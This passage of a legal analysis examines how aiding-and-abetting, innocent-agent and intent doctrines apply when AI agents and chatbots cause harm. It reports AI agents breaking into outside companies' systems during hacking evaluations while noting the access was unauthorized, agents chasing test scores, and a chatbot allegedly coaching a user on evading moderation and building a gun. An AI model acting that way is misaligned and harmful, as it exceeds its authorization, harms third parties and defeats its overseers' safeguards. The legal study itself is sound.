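The court drew on section 876(b) of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which makes a helper liable for giving substantial assistance or encouragement while knowing that the other person's conduct is a breach of duty. Hamilton did not know that Welch would kill anyone, but the judges concluded that she knew he was committing some kind of property crime, and that violence was a foreseeable result. To decide whether help was substantial, they considered the kind of act, the amount of help, how long it lasted, and the defendant's presence, relationship to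 the wrongdoer, and state of mind. Hamilton's bookkeeping was modest help, but she had provided it for years.

English tort law is harder on claimants, because helping someone commit a tort does not by itself make the helper liable. Under *Fish & Fish v Sea Shepherd UK* (2015), the helper must have shared a common design with the main wrongdoer, and the act they planned must be a tort. In *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024), the Supreme Court added that the helper must know the facts that make the act wrongful, even if the main wrongdoer is strictly liable.

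US criminal law has the same first element but a stricter mental element. Prosecutors must prove that someone committed the underlying offence and that the accused specifically intended to help, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Elements Of Aiding And Abetting*. The Department's manual traces the intent requirement to Judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1938 that an accomplice must take part in the venture "as in something that he wishes to bring about". The main offender need not be convicted, but someone must have committed the crime. In *Standefer v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for helping a tax official to take illegal gifts, although a jury had acquitted the official of some of the same charges.

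### How the Supreme Court narrowed the claim

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a US antiterrorism statute. ISIS supporters had used the platforms to recruit and raise money, and the family said the companies knew this and left the accounts up. The Supreme Court unanimously ordered the suit dismissed. It held that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing" (quoted in Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh*, 2023). The companies had treated ISIS like their other billion-plus users. Even the algorithms that recommended ISIS videos did not count as special help, because they matched any content with anyone likely to watch it.

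Two years later, Mexico lost a suit alleging that American gun manufacturers had helped dealers sell weapons illegally to drug traffickers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of Justice Kagan's opinion, which states three limits on this liability. A claimant should normally identify the specific wrongs that the defendant helped with, and one who alleges help with a whole category of wrongdoing must show that the help was pervasive and culpable. Failing to stop a wrong rarely counts as aiding and abetting unless the defendant had an independent duty to act. A merchant who sells to the public does not become an accomplice just by knowing that some customers will misuse the goods.

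Kagan's example of a seller who went too far is Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy that supplied morphine to a small-town doctor. Each month it sold him at least 25 times what an average doctor needed in a year. It gave him special discounts and used high-pressure sales methods, although the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. Mexico, by contrast, did not name the rogue dealers and could not show that the manufacturers, who sold through independent distributors, knew who those dealers were.

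These decisions do not bind state courts on ordinary tort claims. *Taamneh* interpreted an antiterrorism statute, and *Smith & Wesson* interpreted an exception in the statute that protects gun makers from suits. But both drew on general common law principles, so state judges are likely to take them seriously. The decisions also leave some doubt about the mental element. *Reading Minds* (Mentzer, 2025) points out that the Court ultimately decided *Taamneh* on the principle that liability does not usually extend to inaction, although it also discussed what the companies had to know.

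The Court continued in this direction in June 2026, when it rejected a claim by Falun Gong practitioners that US entities had aided human rights abuses overseas, according to *In WLF Victory, Supreme Court Rejects Expansion of Aiding-and-Abetting Liability* (2026), a press release from the Washington Legal Foundation, which had supported the winning side. That ruling, too, concerned federal law, so a state court could still apply *Halberstam* more generously.

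### When the AI system acts and the company helps

The supplier's claim still fails at the first element. The purchasing agent's false credit statement did not breach any duty the agent owed, so there was no wrong for the wholesaler or the developer to assist.

The lawyer might point out that *Halberstam* requires a "wrongful act", not a "tort". In everyday language, lying about someone's credit is wrongful whoever or whatever does it. But the court used the phrase to describe a kind of tort liability, and section 876(b) refers to a breach of duty. The law firm Akerman's summary of *Taamneh* also starts from the rule that tort law imposes liability only when someone commits an actual tort. An English court would reject the lawyer's argument more readily, since *Sea Shepherd* expressly requires a tort.

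A claim against the wholesaler would also fail because none of its staff knew that the agent would send a false statement or use the supplier's login. This claim is therefore weaker than the one under the employer's rule, where the missing tort was by far the biggest problem. Even if a legislature gave AI agents legal duties, as O'Keefe et al. propose, and the agent's lie became a wrong, the wholesaler would not be an accomplice, because it did not knowingly help.

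Only the third element favours the supplier. The wholesaler gave the agent its task, its email account and the authority to place orders, and the agent could not have acted without them. The developer provided the model, but presumably on the same terms as it did to everyone else, so its position is close to that of the gun manufacturers.

The wholesaler's position would be worse if its managers had received weekly reports showing that the agent used other people's logins and invented credit figures, and had left it running because the warehouse was full. They would be rather like Hamilton, who profited from Welch's business and did not ask what he did in the evenings. The first element would still be missing. But managers who knew this much may have committed a wrong of their own, and the law has an old doctrine for holding people liable when they use someone blameless to commit a wrong.

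### Causing harm through an innocent agent

Suppose a trader gives a clerk a false balance sheet and tells the clerk to read it to a lender. The clerk believes the figures and so commits no deceit. The clerk is an innocent agent, like a courier who unknowingly delivers a bomb, and the trader is the wrongdoer.

Under section 877(a) of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, people are liable for harm from conduct that they order or induce if they know or should know of circumstances that would make the conduct tortious if it were their own. US criminal law has a similar rule in 18 U.S.C. section 2(b), which punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a federal offence if that person or another performed it directly. This differs from aiding and abetting. The Sixth Circuit's model jury instruction *Aiding and Abetting* first requires proof that the crime was committed, and the same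 set of instructions covers "Causing an Act" separately.

Neither rule was written with software in mind. A defendant who used a program to do harm would gain little by arguing that the program is not "another" under section 877, which refers to the tortious conduct "of another". A court that follows the instrument theory could accept that argument, but if the program is only a tool, its user acted directly and the claimant does not need section 877. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), an Iowa couple had rigged a shotgun in their unoccupied farmhouse to fire when someone opened a bedroom door, and it shot a trespasser in the leg. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld a $30,000 award against the couple, whose liability did not depend on whether the gun itself owed a duty.

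Section 2(b) is easier. It does not mention an intermediary, and the official note to the 1948 revision of the federal criminal code explains that the section covers someone who causes a crime through "an innocent agent or instrumentality". A computer program seems to be a clear example of an instrumentality. So a fraudster who has an AI agent send false invoices is in no better position than one who has an unsuspecting secretary send them.

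The difficulty for the supplier is what the defendant must have known or intended. Section 2(b) requires the defendant to have caused the act wilfully and with the state of mind the offence requires, which for fraud is an intent to defraud. Section 877(a) is broader because it also covers a defendant who should have known that the conduct would be tortious, but the defendant must still have ordered or induced that conduct. The trader in the example told the clerk to read out the false figures. If the trader had only told the clerk to get a loan by Friday, and the clerk had made up the figures, the trader would not have ordered the lie.

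The wholesaler did not order its agent's lie either. Its instruction did not tell the agent to get stock by whatever means worked, though the supplier's lawyer could describe it that way. The claim would be much stronger if the instruction had been that broad and the manager had known that the agent tended to lie when supplies ran short. Deceit covers people who do not care whether a statement is true, and a manager who gives the order expecting a lie does not seem to care.

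The person giving the order can be liable without having planned every step. In *R v Michael*, an English case of 1840, a mother who wanted to kill her baby gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse decided that the baby didn't need it and left it on the mantelpiece, where the nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder because she got the result she wanted through an innocent child, even though she had not thought of using him. By the same reasoning, a manager who wants an AI agent to deceive a supplier commits deceit even if the agent chooses the wording and the moment. The supplier will struggle to use this reasoning because nobody at the wholesaler wanted it deceived.

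International criminal lawyers have had to work out the same boundary for weapons. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, separates crimes committed *with* AI from crimes committed *by* AI. In one of his scenarios, a cyberwarfare specialist secretly corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it will mistake hospitals for military targets. The enemy's soldiers rely on it and bomb civilians. The specialist intended that result and used both the soldiers and the software to achieve it. In another scenario, a general knows that an autonomous weapon has misidentified civilians before, but deploys it in a city anyway, and it destroys a school. The general did not want this, so whether he is criminally liable depends on how much risk he knowingly accepted and on what the crime requires.

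Domestic criminal law can also hold people like the general liable, if they knew enough. Marjorie Knoller kept two large, aggressive dogs in a San Francisco apartment building. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* recounts about 30 incidents in which the dogs were out of control or threatened people and other dogs. She kept walking them unmuzzled, and they killed a neighbour. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, and the California Supreme Court later said that this kind of murder requires the defendant to be aware of endangering another person's life. The dogs committed no crime, but nobody had to prove one, because Knoller was guilty for what she herself knew and did.

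Someone surprised by what an AI system did has neither the fraudster's purpose nor Knoller's knowledge, but may still have been careless, which is a separate claim. In *Whodunit?*, Pearson would protect end users from even that claim, while leaving those who acted intentionally or recklessly liable. He would expect AI companies to filter out careless uses. His example is a grandparent who runs a small blog and unwittingly posts a defamatory story that an AI system made up. The protection seems fair to the grandparent, but it would be harder to defend for a wholesaler that lets an agent write to its suppliers without review, if it covered businesses of that kind.

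### When a human commits the wrong and a chatbot helps

The first element is easy to meet when a person commits the wrong with an AI system's help. A mass shooter, for example, is plainly a primary wrongdoer. Several suits now accuse OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, of helping such people, and the parties dispute the other two elements.

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured dozens in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. Victims and their families have sued OpenAI for negligence and for aiding and abetting the attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described scenes of gun violence, and that its staff had discussed calling the police and decided against it. *Mother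 Jones* later reported that ChatGPT had advised her on avoiding OpenAI's content moderation and told her how to make a 3D-printed gun. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, covers both reports in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026).

The April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which two people died, led to a different kind of suit. *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?* (Sheppard, 2026) reports that on the day of the attack, the gunman asked ChatGPT how the country would react to a shooting at his university and when the student union was busiest. A victim's family alleges that ChatGPT also identified guns from his photos, explained how to load them, and told him how many deaths would attract national attention. The counts News4JAX (2026) lists include negligence, product liability and negligent entrustment (carelessly giving something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it).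 They do not include aiding and abetting, and the gunman is the only defendant accused of battery.

The two cases show why knowledge matters. In the Florida case, any sign of the gunman's plan may have existed only in his conversation with ChatGPT. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he intended. Unless a court treats what ChatGPT registered as OpenAI's own knowledge, a claim for aiding and abetting would have little support.

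The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can point to decisions by people at OpenAI. In suits filed in September, plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's global affairs team rejected recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies, according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that survivors allege the company knew of the planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone. British Columbia has also sued, and it too alleges that OpenAI's leaders overruled their staff.

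But these allegations attribute the knowledge to OpenAI's staff and the help to ChatGPT. The staff who knew about Van Rootselaar are accused of failing to act, and under *Smith & Wesson* a failure to act rarely counts as aiding and abetting without an independent duty. ChatGPT is accused of helping her through answers that perhaps nobody at OpenAI read. A court could combine the two and conclude that the company knew she was dangerous and kept helping her. That would be easier if the staff had left her account open after learning of the danger, but they closed it. She evidently kept using ChatGPT anyway, since the parties disagree about what it told her that autumn.

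OpenAI's main argument therefore bears on both claims. It says it has no special duty to warn of the kind a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. California's highest court recognised a therapist's duty to protect such a person in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Without such a duty, OpenAI's silence is probably not negligent, and it is also a weak basis for an aiding and abetting claim.

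The plaintiffs have a better answer to *Taamneh* on assistance. The Supreme Court stressed that the social media companies had not advised ISIS or given it special treatment. A chatbot that explains how to build a gun has given advice written for the person asking. *Artificial Guilt?* treats detailed help as one sign that a defendant meant to assist a crime. It contrasts FedEx, which shipped drugs for illegal online pharmacies on the same terms as any other parcel, with Backpage, a classified ads site whose staff edited prostitution ads and coached advertisers on getting past its moderation. Prosecutors dropped the FedEx case four days into the trial, while five Backpage officers pleaded guilty or were convicted.

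If the *Mother Jones* report is accurate, what ChatGPT did looks much like what Backpage's staff did, but the comparison is weaker on intent. Backpage's managers wanted the advertisements because they were the business. OpenAI built the moderation that ChatGPT was allegedly helping Van Rootselaar to avoid, so it is hard to argue that the company wanted her to succeed.

OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures count against any intention to help her, but they do not show that the remaining answers were harmless. They could also help the plaintiffs, because OpenAI's systems had apparently detected dangerous requests many times.

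Criminal prosecutors face a further obstacle, because they may have to prove more than knowledge. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's role in the university shooting. Sheppard, a criminal defence specialist, compares OpenAI's position with that of Lauria, who ran a telephone answering service in California in the 1960s. Lauria knew that some of his customers were prostitutes, but gave them no special treatment and charged them nothing extra. A state appeals court held that his knowledge alone did not make him a criminal. Civil claimants can rely on *Halberstam*'s lower standard of knowing assistance, but defendants will quote Learned Hand's language about wishing the crime to succeed, which *Smith & Wesson* repeats.

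A person who dies by suicide has normally committed no tort against anyone, so the maker of a chatbot that "aided" the suicide has not, in the strict sense, aided and abetted a wrong. Criminal law fills this gap with separate offences in both California and England for deliberately assisting or encouraging a suicide, although suicide itself is not a crime. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports that a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in June 2026 over her daughter's death, one of a growing number of suits that accuse ChatGPT of encouraging or aiding self-harm. Families suing an AI company will usually do better to rely on the company's own negligence or on a defect in its product.

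State attorneys general have taken both approaches. Florida's civil suit of June 2026 accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting mass shooters, according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. The eight states that sued in October mostly avoided the problem. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that their main charge is that OpenAI falsely presented its products as safe, and that they cite help with violence and suicide as evidence of the danger. Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026) reports that the suits rely on consumer protection laws. A state that proves OpenAI misled its customers has proved a wrong by OpenAI and does not have to show that anyone there knew about a particular shooter.

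Courts do not appear to have decided yet whether a chatbot's awareness of a user's plan can make its developer an accomplice. In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The motions were still pending in early December. The court may never reach the question, because OpenAI also argues that the cases belong in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

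The closest ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from May 2025. A mother blamed a chatbot company for her son's suicide and accused Google of aiding and abetting the company. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the claim against Google, and the parties later settled. But the alleged wrongdoer was a company, which owes legal duties, and the mother could try to prove what Google knew by showing what its people knew.

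Sheppard would change the criminal law to let prosecutors treat it as the equivalent of a guilty mind when a chatbot has full knowledge of a highly foreseeable crime and still gives answers that plainly help. She leaves open whom they would punish. That question is simpler in a civil suit, because the developer would pay. It is harder to explain why a company should count as knowing something that none of its people knew.

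## Supplying a state of mind when the wrong requires one

Even if a court treated the purchasing agent's message as the wholesaler's own, the supplier suing in deceit would still have to prove that somebody knew the credit statement was false or did not care whether it was true. The supplier's lawyer can look for that state of mind in the people who programmed the system, in the wholesaler's staff, or in the system's behaviour.

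### Wrongs that carelessness does not prove

A driver who sincerely believed the road was clear is still liable in negligence if a reasonable driver would have looked again. But deceit depends on what the defendant actually believed. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of a tramway company told investors that it had the right to run its trams by steam. The company first needed the Board of Trade's consent, which the directors took for granted, but the Board refused it for most of the route. The House of Lords held that the directors had not committed deceit, because they honestly believed what they had written.

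Defamation means publishing a false statement that damages someone's reputation. In English law, a publisher can generally be liable without knowing that the statement was false. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper printed a comic story about an invented churchwarden called Artemus Jones, and a real barrister of that name won damages. US constitutional law, by contrast, requires a public figure to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A private person suing over a matter of public concern must prove at least negligence.

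Computer access laws also require a particular state of mind. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to get access and knowledge that the access is unauthorized. Someone who accesses another person's account by accident commits neither offence.

### The intrusions during testing at OpenAI and Anthropic

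These laws became relevant to AI developers in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were looking for answers to a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had run them with fewer safeguards than its public models have. The company called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

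The agents' logged reasoning contains passages that would be damaging evidence against a human. In one, an agent noted that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, but might produce a solution. Another reasoned that it should not do unauthorized harm to real systems and paused, but a different agent then told it to go ahead.

Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' real systems, in incidents going back to April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was untrue because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company.

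Anthropic's three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company in four runs. It recognized each time that the company was real, and it never stopped for that reason, though in two runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.
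- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is a model's tendency to act as its developers intend.

If human testers had done the same things, their beliefs would have mattered a great deal. A tester who honestly thought the whole network was a simulation would have a good answer to a charge under the Computer Misuse Act. A tester who believed that the real company had agreed to take part would perhaps have one too. A tester who knew the company was real and did not believe it had agreed would be in serious trouble. The law can already separate these cases, but its way of doing so was made for defendants with minds.

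### The programmers' knowledge

The best-known decision on whose knowledge counts when software acts is *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract dispute in which Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2 traded there through an automated program. One day in April 2017, after Quoine had failed to update some of its systems, the exchange lost access to outside prices and had few orders left. B2C2's program could not calculate a normal price, so it used a fallback price its programmer had set. It sold ether at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate, to customers whose positions the exchange was closing automatically.

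Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 had known about it, which can make a contract void. But no human on either side knew about the trades as they happened.

Four of the five judges considered the programmer's state of mind from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They did so because the program was deterministic. The same input always produced the same output, so whatever it did followed from what he had written. The majority asked whether he had known, or at least had reason to know, that anyone who accepted the fallback price would be acting by mistake, and whether he had meant to exploit this. They found that he had not, because he had chosen the price to protect B2C2 when the exchange had too few orders. They also held that the buyers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate,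 not about a term of the contract. The trades stood, and Quoine was liable for breaking its contract with B2C2.

Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He considered it obvious that such a trader would have realized something had gone badly wrong. His test does not depend on what the programmer thought beforehand.

The majority's approach makes sense for a program with a fallback price, since a person chose the number, but it works badly for a large language model. Nobody at the developer wrote the false credit statement or knew anything about the wholesaler's finances, and nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target. A court that examined the engineers' minds would find only general expectations about what the system might do. The trial judge in *Quoine* anticipated this problem and noted that the law might have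 to develop differently for a computer that could be said to have a mind of its own.

The approach also tends to favour the company that uses the software, as it favoured B2C2. A programmer who has never thought about a possible harm does not know about it, so the less a company considers what its system might do, the safer it is from liability. This may be tolerable when a court is deciding whether to cancel a contract, but it is harder to defend when the victim of a false statement is seeking compensation.

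### The staff's knowledge

A court can instead consider everyone at the company, including people who never touched the code. A Georgia trial court did this in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT about a gun-rights group's lawsuit against Washington's attorney general. ChatGPT told him, falsely, that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host who had nothing to do with it, of embezzling the group's money. Riehl realized within about 90 minutes that the claim was false, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

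Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three separate grounds. One was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because ChatGPT had warned him about its limits and he had material that contradicted the output. Another was that Walters had no damages to recover, since he admitted that he had suffered no actual loss and he had not asked OpenAI for a correction before suing.

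The remaining ground was that Walters had not proved fault. The judge held that he was a public figure and had to prove actual malice. Walters pointed out that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could make things up, but the judge held that this did not amount to knowing that the statement about him was probably false. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the statement when ChatGPT produced it. Walters had not proved negligence either. OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and had warned users about them, and he had no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently.

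The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning about knowledge seems right. Every developer knows that its models sometimes produce false statements. If that knowledge were enough, every error would count as a deliberate lie, and the requirement would exclude nothing. More specific knowledge should count. If Walters had told OpenAI about the false claim, and ChatGPT had kept repeating it for months, he could have identified people at the company who knew about it.

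Companies add a difficulty because different employees may each know part of the truth. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), the owner of a bungalow knew that it had serious structural problems, and his agent, who did not know this, recommended it to a buyer. The Court of Appeal refused to find fraud by combining the owner's knowledge with the agent's statement when neither had committed fraud alone. US courts have sometimes been more willing to combine different people's knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about unreported cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court let a jury treat a bank as knowing everything its employees knew between them. But for fraud, courts often look for one responsible person who knew that the statement was false, as another federal appeals court did in *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004).

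The first suit over the Hugging Face intrusion raises all of these questions. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in California on September 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the complaint's claim that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused someone to access them, which California's computer crime law prohibits. To establish knowledge, LASST alleges both that the agents themselves "knowingly" accessed the systems and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*.

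Some evidence supports the allegation about staff. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the claim is that the company knew its agents were "running amok". OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team saw in late May that agents were getting forbidden internet access. It says the people who dealt with a security incident in early July did not understand the significance of this, and the tests then resumed.

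That is probably not enough. Knowing that an agent has reached the internet is far from knowing that it will break into a particular company. Wilful blindness, as the US Supreme Court defined it in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), requires a person to believe that a fact is very likely true and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A team that notices a warning sign and fails to tell the right colleagues has been careless rather than wilfully blind. LASST would have a stronger case with a message from someone who expected the agents to attack outsiders and let the test continue anyway.

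LASST also relies on California's AB 316, but that statute only removes a defence, and LASST must still prove knowledge. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, a commentary from the law firm Jones Walker, that the statute does not create strict liability and that causation and foreseeability can still be disputed.

OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST seeks an injunction and no damages, and it must show that it was itself injured. As its injury, it cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and others about the incident. Its founder said that Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff but was not acting.

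California's attorney general chose claims that depend less on anyone's state of mind. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, relies on the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards. That knowledge is easier to prove than knowledge of the attack, because people at OpenAI plainly knew which safeguards they had turned off. The complaint also says that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which makes it hard for OpenAI to claim that the attack was a surprise.

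The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its testing. Under California's unfair competition law, a statement that is likely to deceive people can be unlawful even if nobody meant it to deceive. The state wants an injunction, the company's profits from the conduct, and $2,500 for each violation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

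OpenAI does not appear to have been criminally charged by early December 2026. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive later said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not generally require malice, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that OpenAI intended the access. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, describes a debate about whether to use that statute, regulation by the Federal Trade Commission or new federal laws against AI companies, and suggests that existing law may not provide a clear answer.

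### The purpose shown by the system's behaviour

If no human knew enough, a court could look at what the system did. Judges and juries routinely infer human intentions from conduct because they can't observe intentions directly. O'Keefe et al. would use an AI system's plans and logged reasoning as evidence in much the same way.

Anthropic's incidents suggest that such an inquiry could be useful. A court could use the logs to distinguish a model that stopped when it learned the truth from one that carried on, without deciding whether either was conscious. Logs are imperfect evidence, since a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its output. But human witnesses also give unreliable accounts of their own motives.

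The OpenAI logs are less clear-cut. When one agent recognizes that an attack would be unauthorized and another tells it to continue, the knowledge and the decision belong to different agents. A court would face the *Armstrong* problem again, this time among several hundred agents.

It would also have to explain why the system's state of mind should count against the company. The law can treat a purchasing manager's knowledge as the company's, but no established rule does this for software. Three academic proposals try to fill this gap, and they differ in how much of the mental element they keep.

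#### Intent as a legal function

Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, call an AI system a "phantom agent" because it acts in the world but cannot bear legal responsibility. Their 2026 white paper argues that the law has always treated intent functionally. As Lee and colleagues summarize it, courts infer intent from conduct, attribute it to corporations that have no minds, and sometimes construct it to serve a policy. On the paper's argument, courts could therefore treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and hold a person or company, rather than the AI, responsible for it.

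Gervais and Nay would have courts consider five factors:

- how far the system went beyond what a human had directed
- whether it kept pursuing a goal past obstacles
- whether its design encouraged people to trust it or become attached to it
- whether anyone can explain or reconstruct its behaviour
- where it operated, including whether the setting was high-risk or the users vulnerable

Of the factors, only persistence towards a goal looks much like evidence of intention. A high-risk setting may be a good reason to make a company pay, but it does not show that a system meant to do anything. It is unclear which way opacity should count, because if nobody can reconstruct what a system did, a court has less reason to think the conduct was intentional but may have more reason to want someone to be liable. None of the factors covers whether the system had information showing that its statement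 was false, which matters most in deceit.

The comparison with corporations is also limited. A corporation has no mind of its own, but the knowledge courts attribute to it normally comes from a human being. Gervais and Nay would attribute to a company something that no human knew. That may be a sensible policy, but it is not part of existing corporate law.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the proposal with *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which the judge let several claims proceed on allegations about product design and foreseeability. Those claims did not need a theory of artificial intent, so the case is little guide to how a court would handle deceit. The proposal is meant to identify a mental state from function, but several of its factors would let a court construct one because liability seems desirable.

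#### Stand-ins for intent, foresight and care

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, reject the idea that an AI system can have a guilty mind. They propose examining its direction towards a goal in place of intent, its predictive processing in place of foresight, and its safety design in place of a standard of care. A court would place these three features on a map of the people, companies and AI systems involved, and use it to divide responsibility among the humans.

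Mukherjee and Chang give the example of a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates subordinate agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material to complete the report. The user gave a lawful instruction, the developer built a general-purpose tool, and nobody can sue the agents. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to look past the agents' autonomy to the human choices behind it. Otherwise, they argue, liability can fall on whoever was closest to the harm. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

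The safety design is the most useful of their three stand-ins, because people chose it. OpenAI's decision to test hacking models with reduced safeguards is some evidence of how careful OpenAI was. But courts already assess care in negligence claims, and poor care does not prove that anyone knew of or intended the harm. Predictive processing also proves too little. Every language model works by prediction, even when it writes a harmless email, so a court would need evidence that the model had predicted this particular harm.

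Inferring human intent from the system's goals is riskier still, because a system may pursue a goal that nobody gave it, and such a goal is poor evidence of what its developer wanted. Mukherjee and Chang justify the inference partly by saying that developers train these systems towards rewards that reflect human decision-making. But in the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI found that the agents had departed from the goals of their tasks, and that some kept attacking in pursuit of a test score that further success could not improve.

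The method could still help a court find out what people actually knew. The map might lead to an engineer who saw an agent lie during testing and released it without a fix. If there is no such person, the court can either find no intent or treat the stand-ins as if they were intent. The second option removes the intent requirement, although Mukherjee and Chang describe the method as a way of handling evidence.

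#### Reasonableness in place of intent

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, are more open about changing the requirement. They want the law to presume, where necessary, that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, they would ask whether the people who designed, maintained or used the program had behaved reasonably.

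Ayres and Balkin begin with the reason for requiring a guilty state of mind, which is that people might keep quiet or avoid useful activities if they could be liable for honest mistakes. The US Supreme Court relied on this concern in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), when it required prosecutors in an online threats case to show that the speaker had some awareness of how threatening the messages were. Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give an AI program the same protection, because it has no liberty to protect and does not fear lawsuits.

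This explains why an AI program needs no protection, but the program is not the defendant. A developer who fears lawsuits may block accurate criticism of public figures along with false criticism. Ayres and Balkin consider listeners' interest in receiving information, and reply that the law does not protect malicious human speakers for their listeners' sake. The developer's caution still seems a reason for some hesitation. In defamation, a court would also have to decide whether the Constitution lets it replace actual malice with reasonableness just because a company used software to produce the statement.

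Their presumption about intention covers every foreseeable consequence, but the comment they cite from the Restatement (Second) of Torts does not support one that broad. The comment treats people as wanting a result if they *know* it is certain or substantially certain to follow, but a result can be foreseeable without anyone knowing that it is nearly certain.

In defamation cases, Ayres and Balkin compare a model to a badly designed product, not to a careless or reckless journalist. Designers would have to choose training material carefully, test for defamatory output, filter it, and warn users. A person who wrote a prompt to get damaging claims about a public figure, true or not, would have actual malice. Under this approach, Walters would not have had to prove that anyone at OpenAI knew the statement was false. He would probably still have lost, because the Georgia judge also found no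 evidence of negligence.

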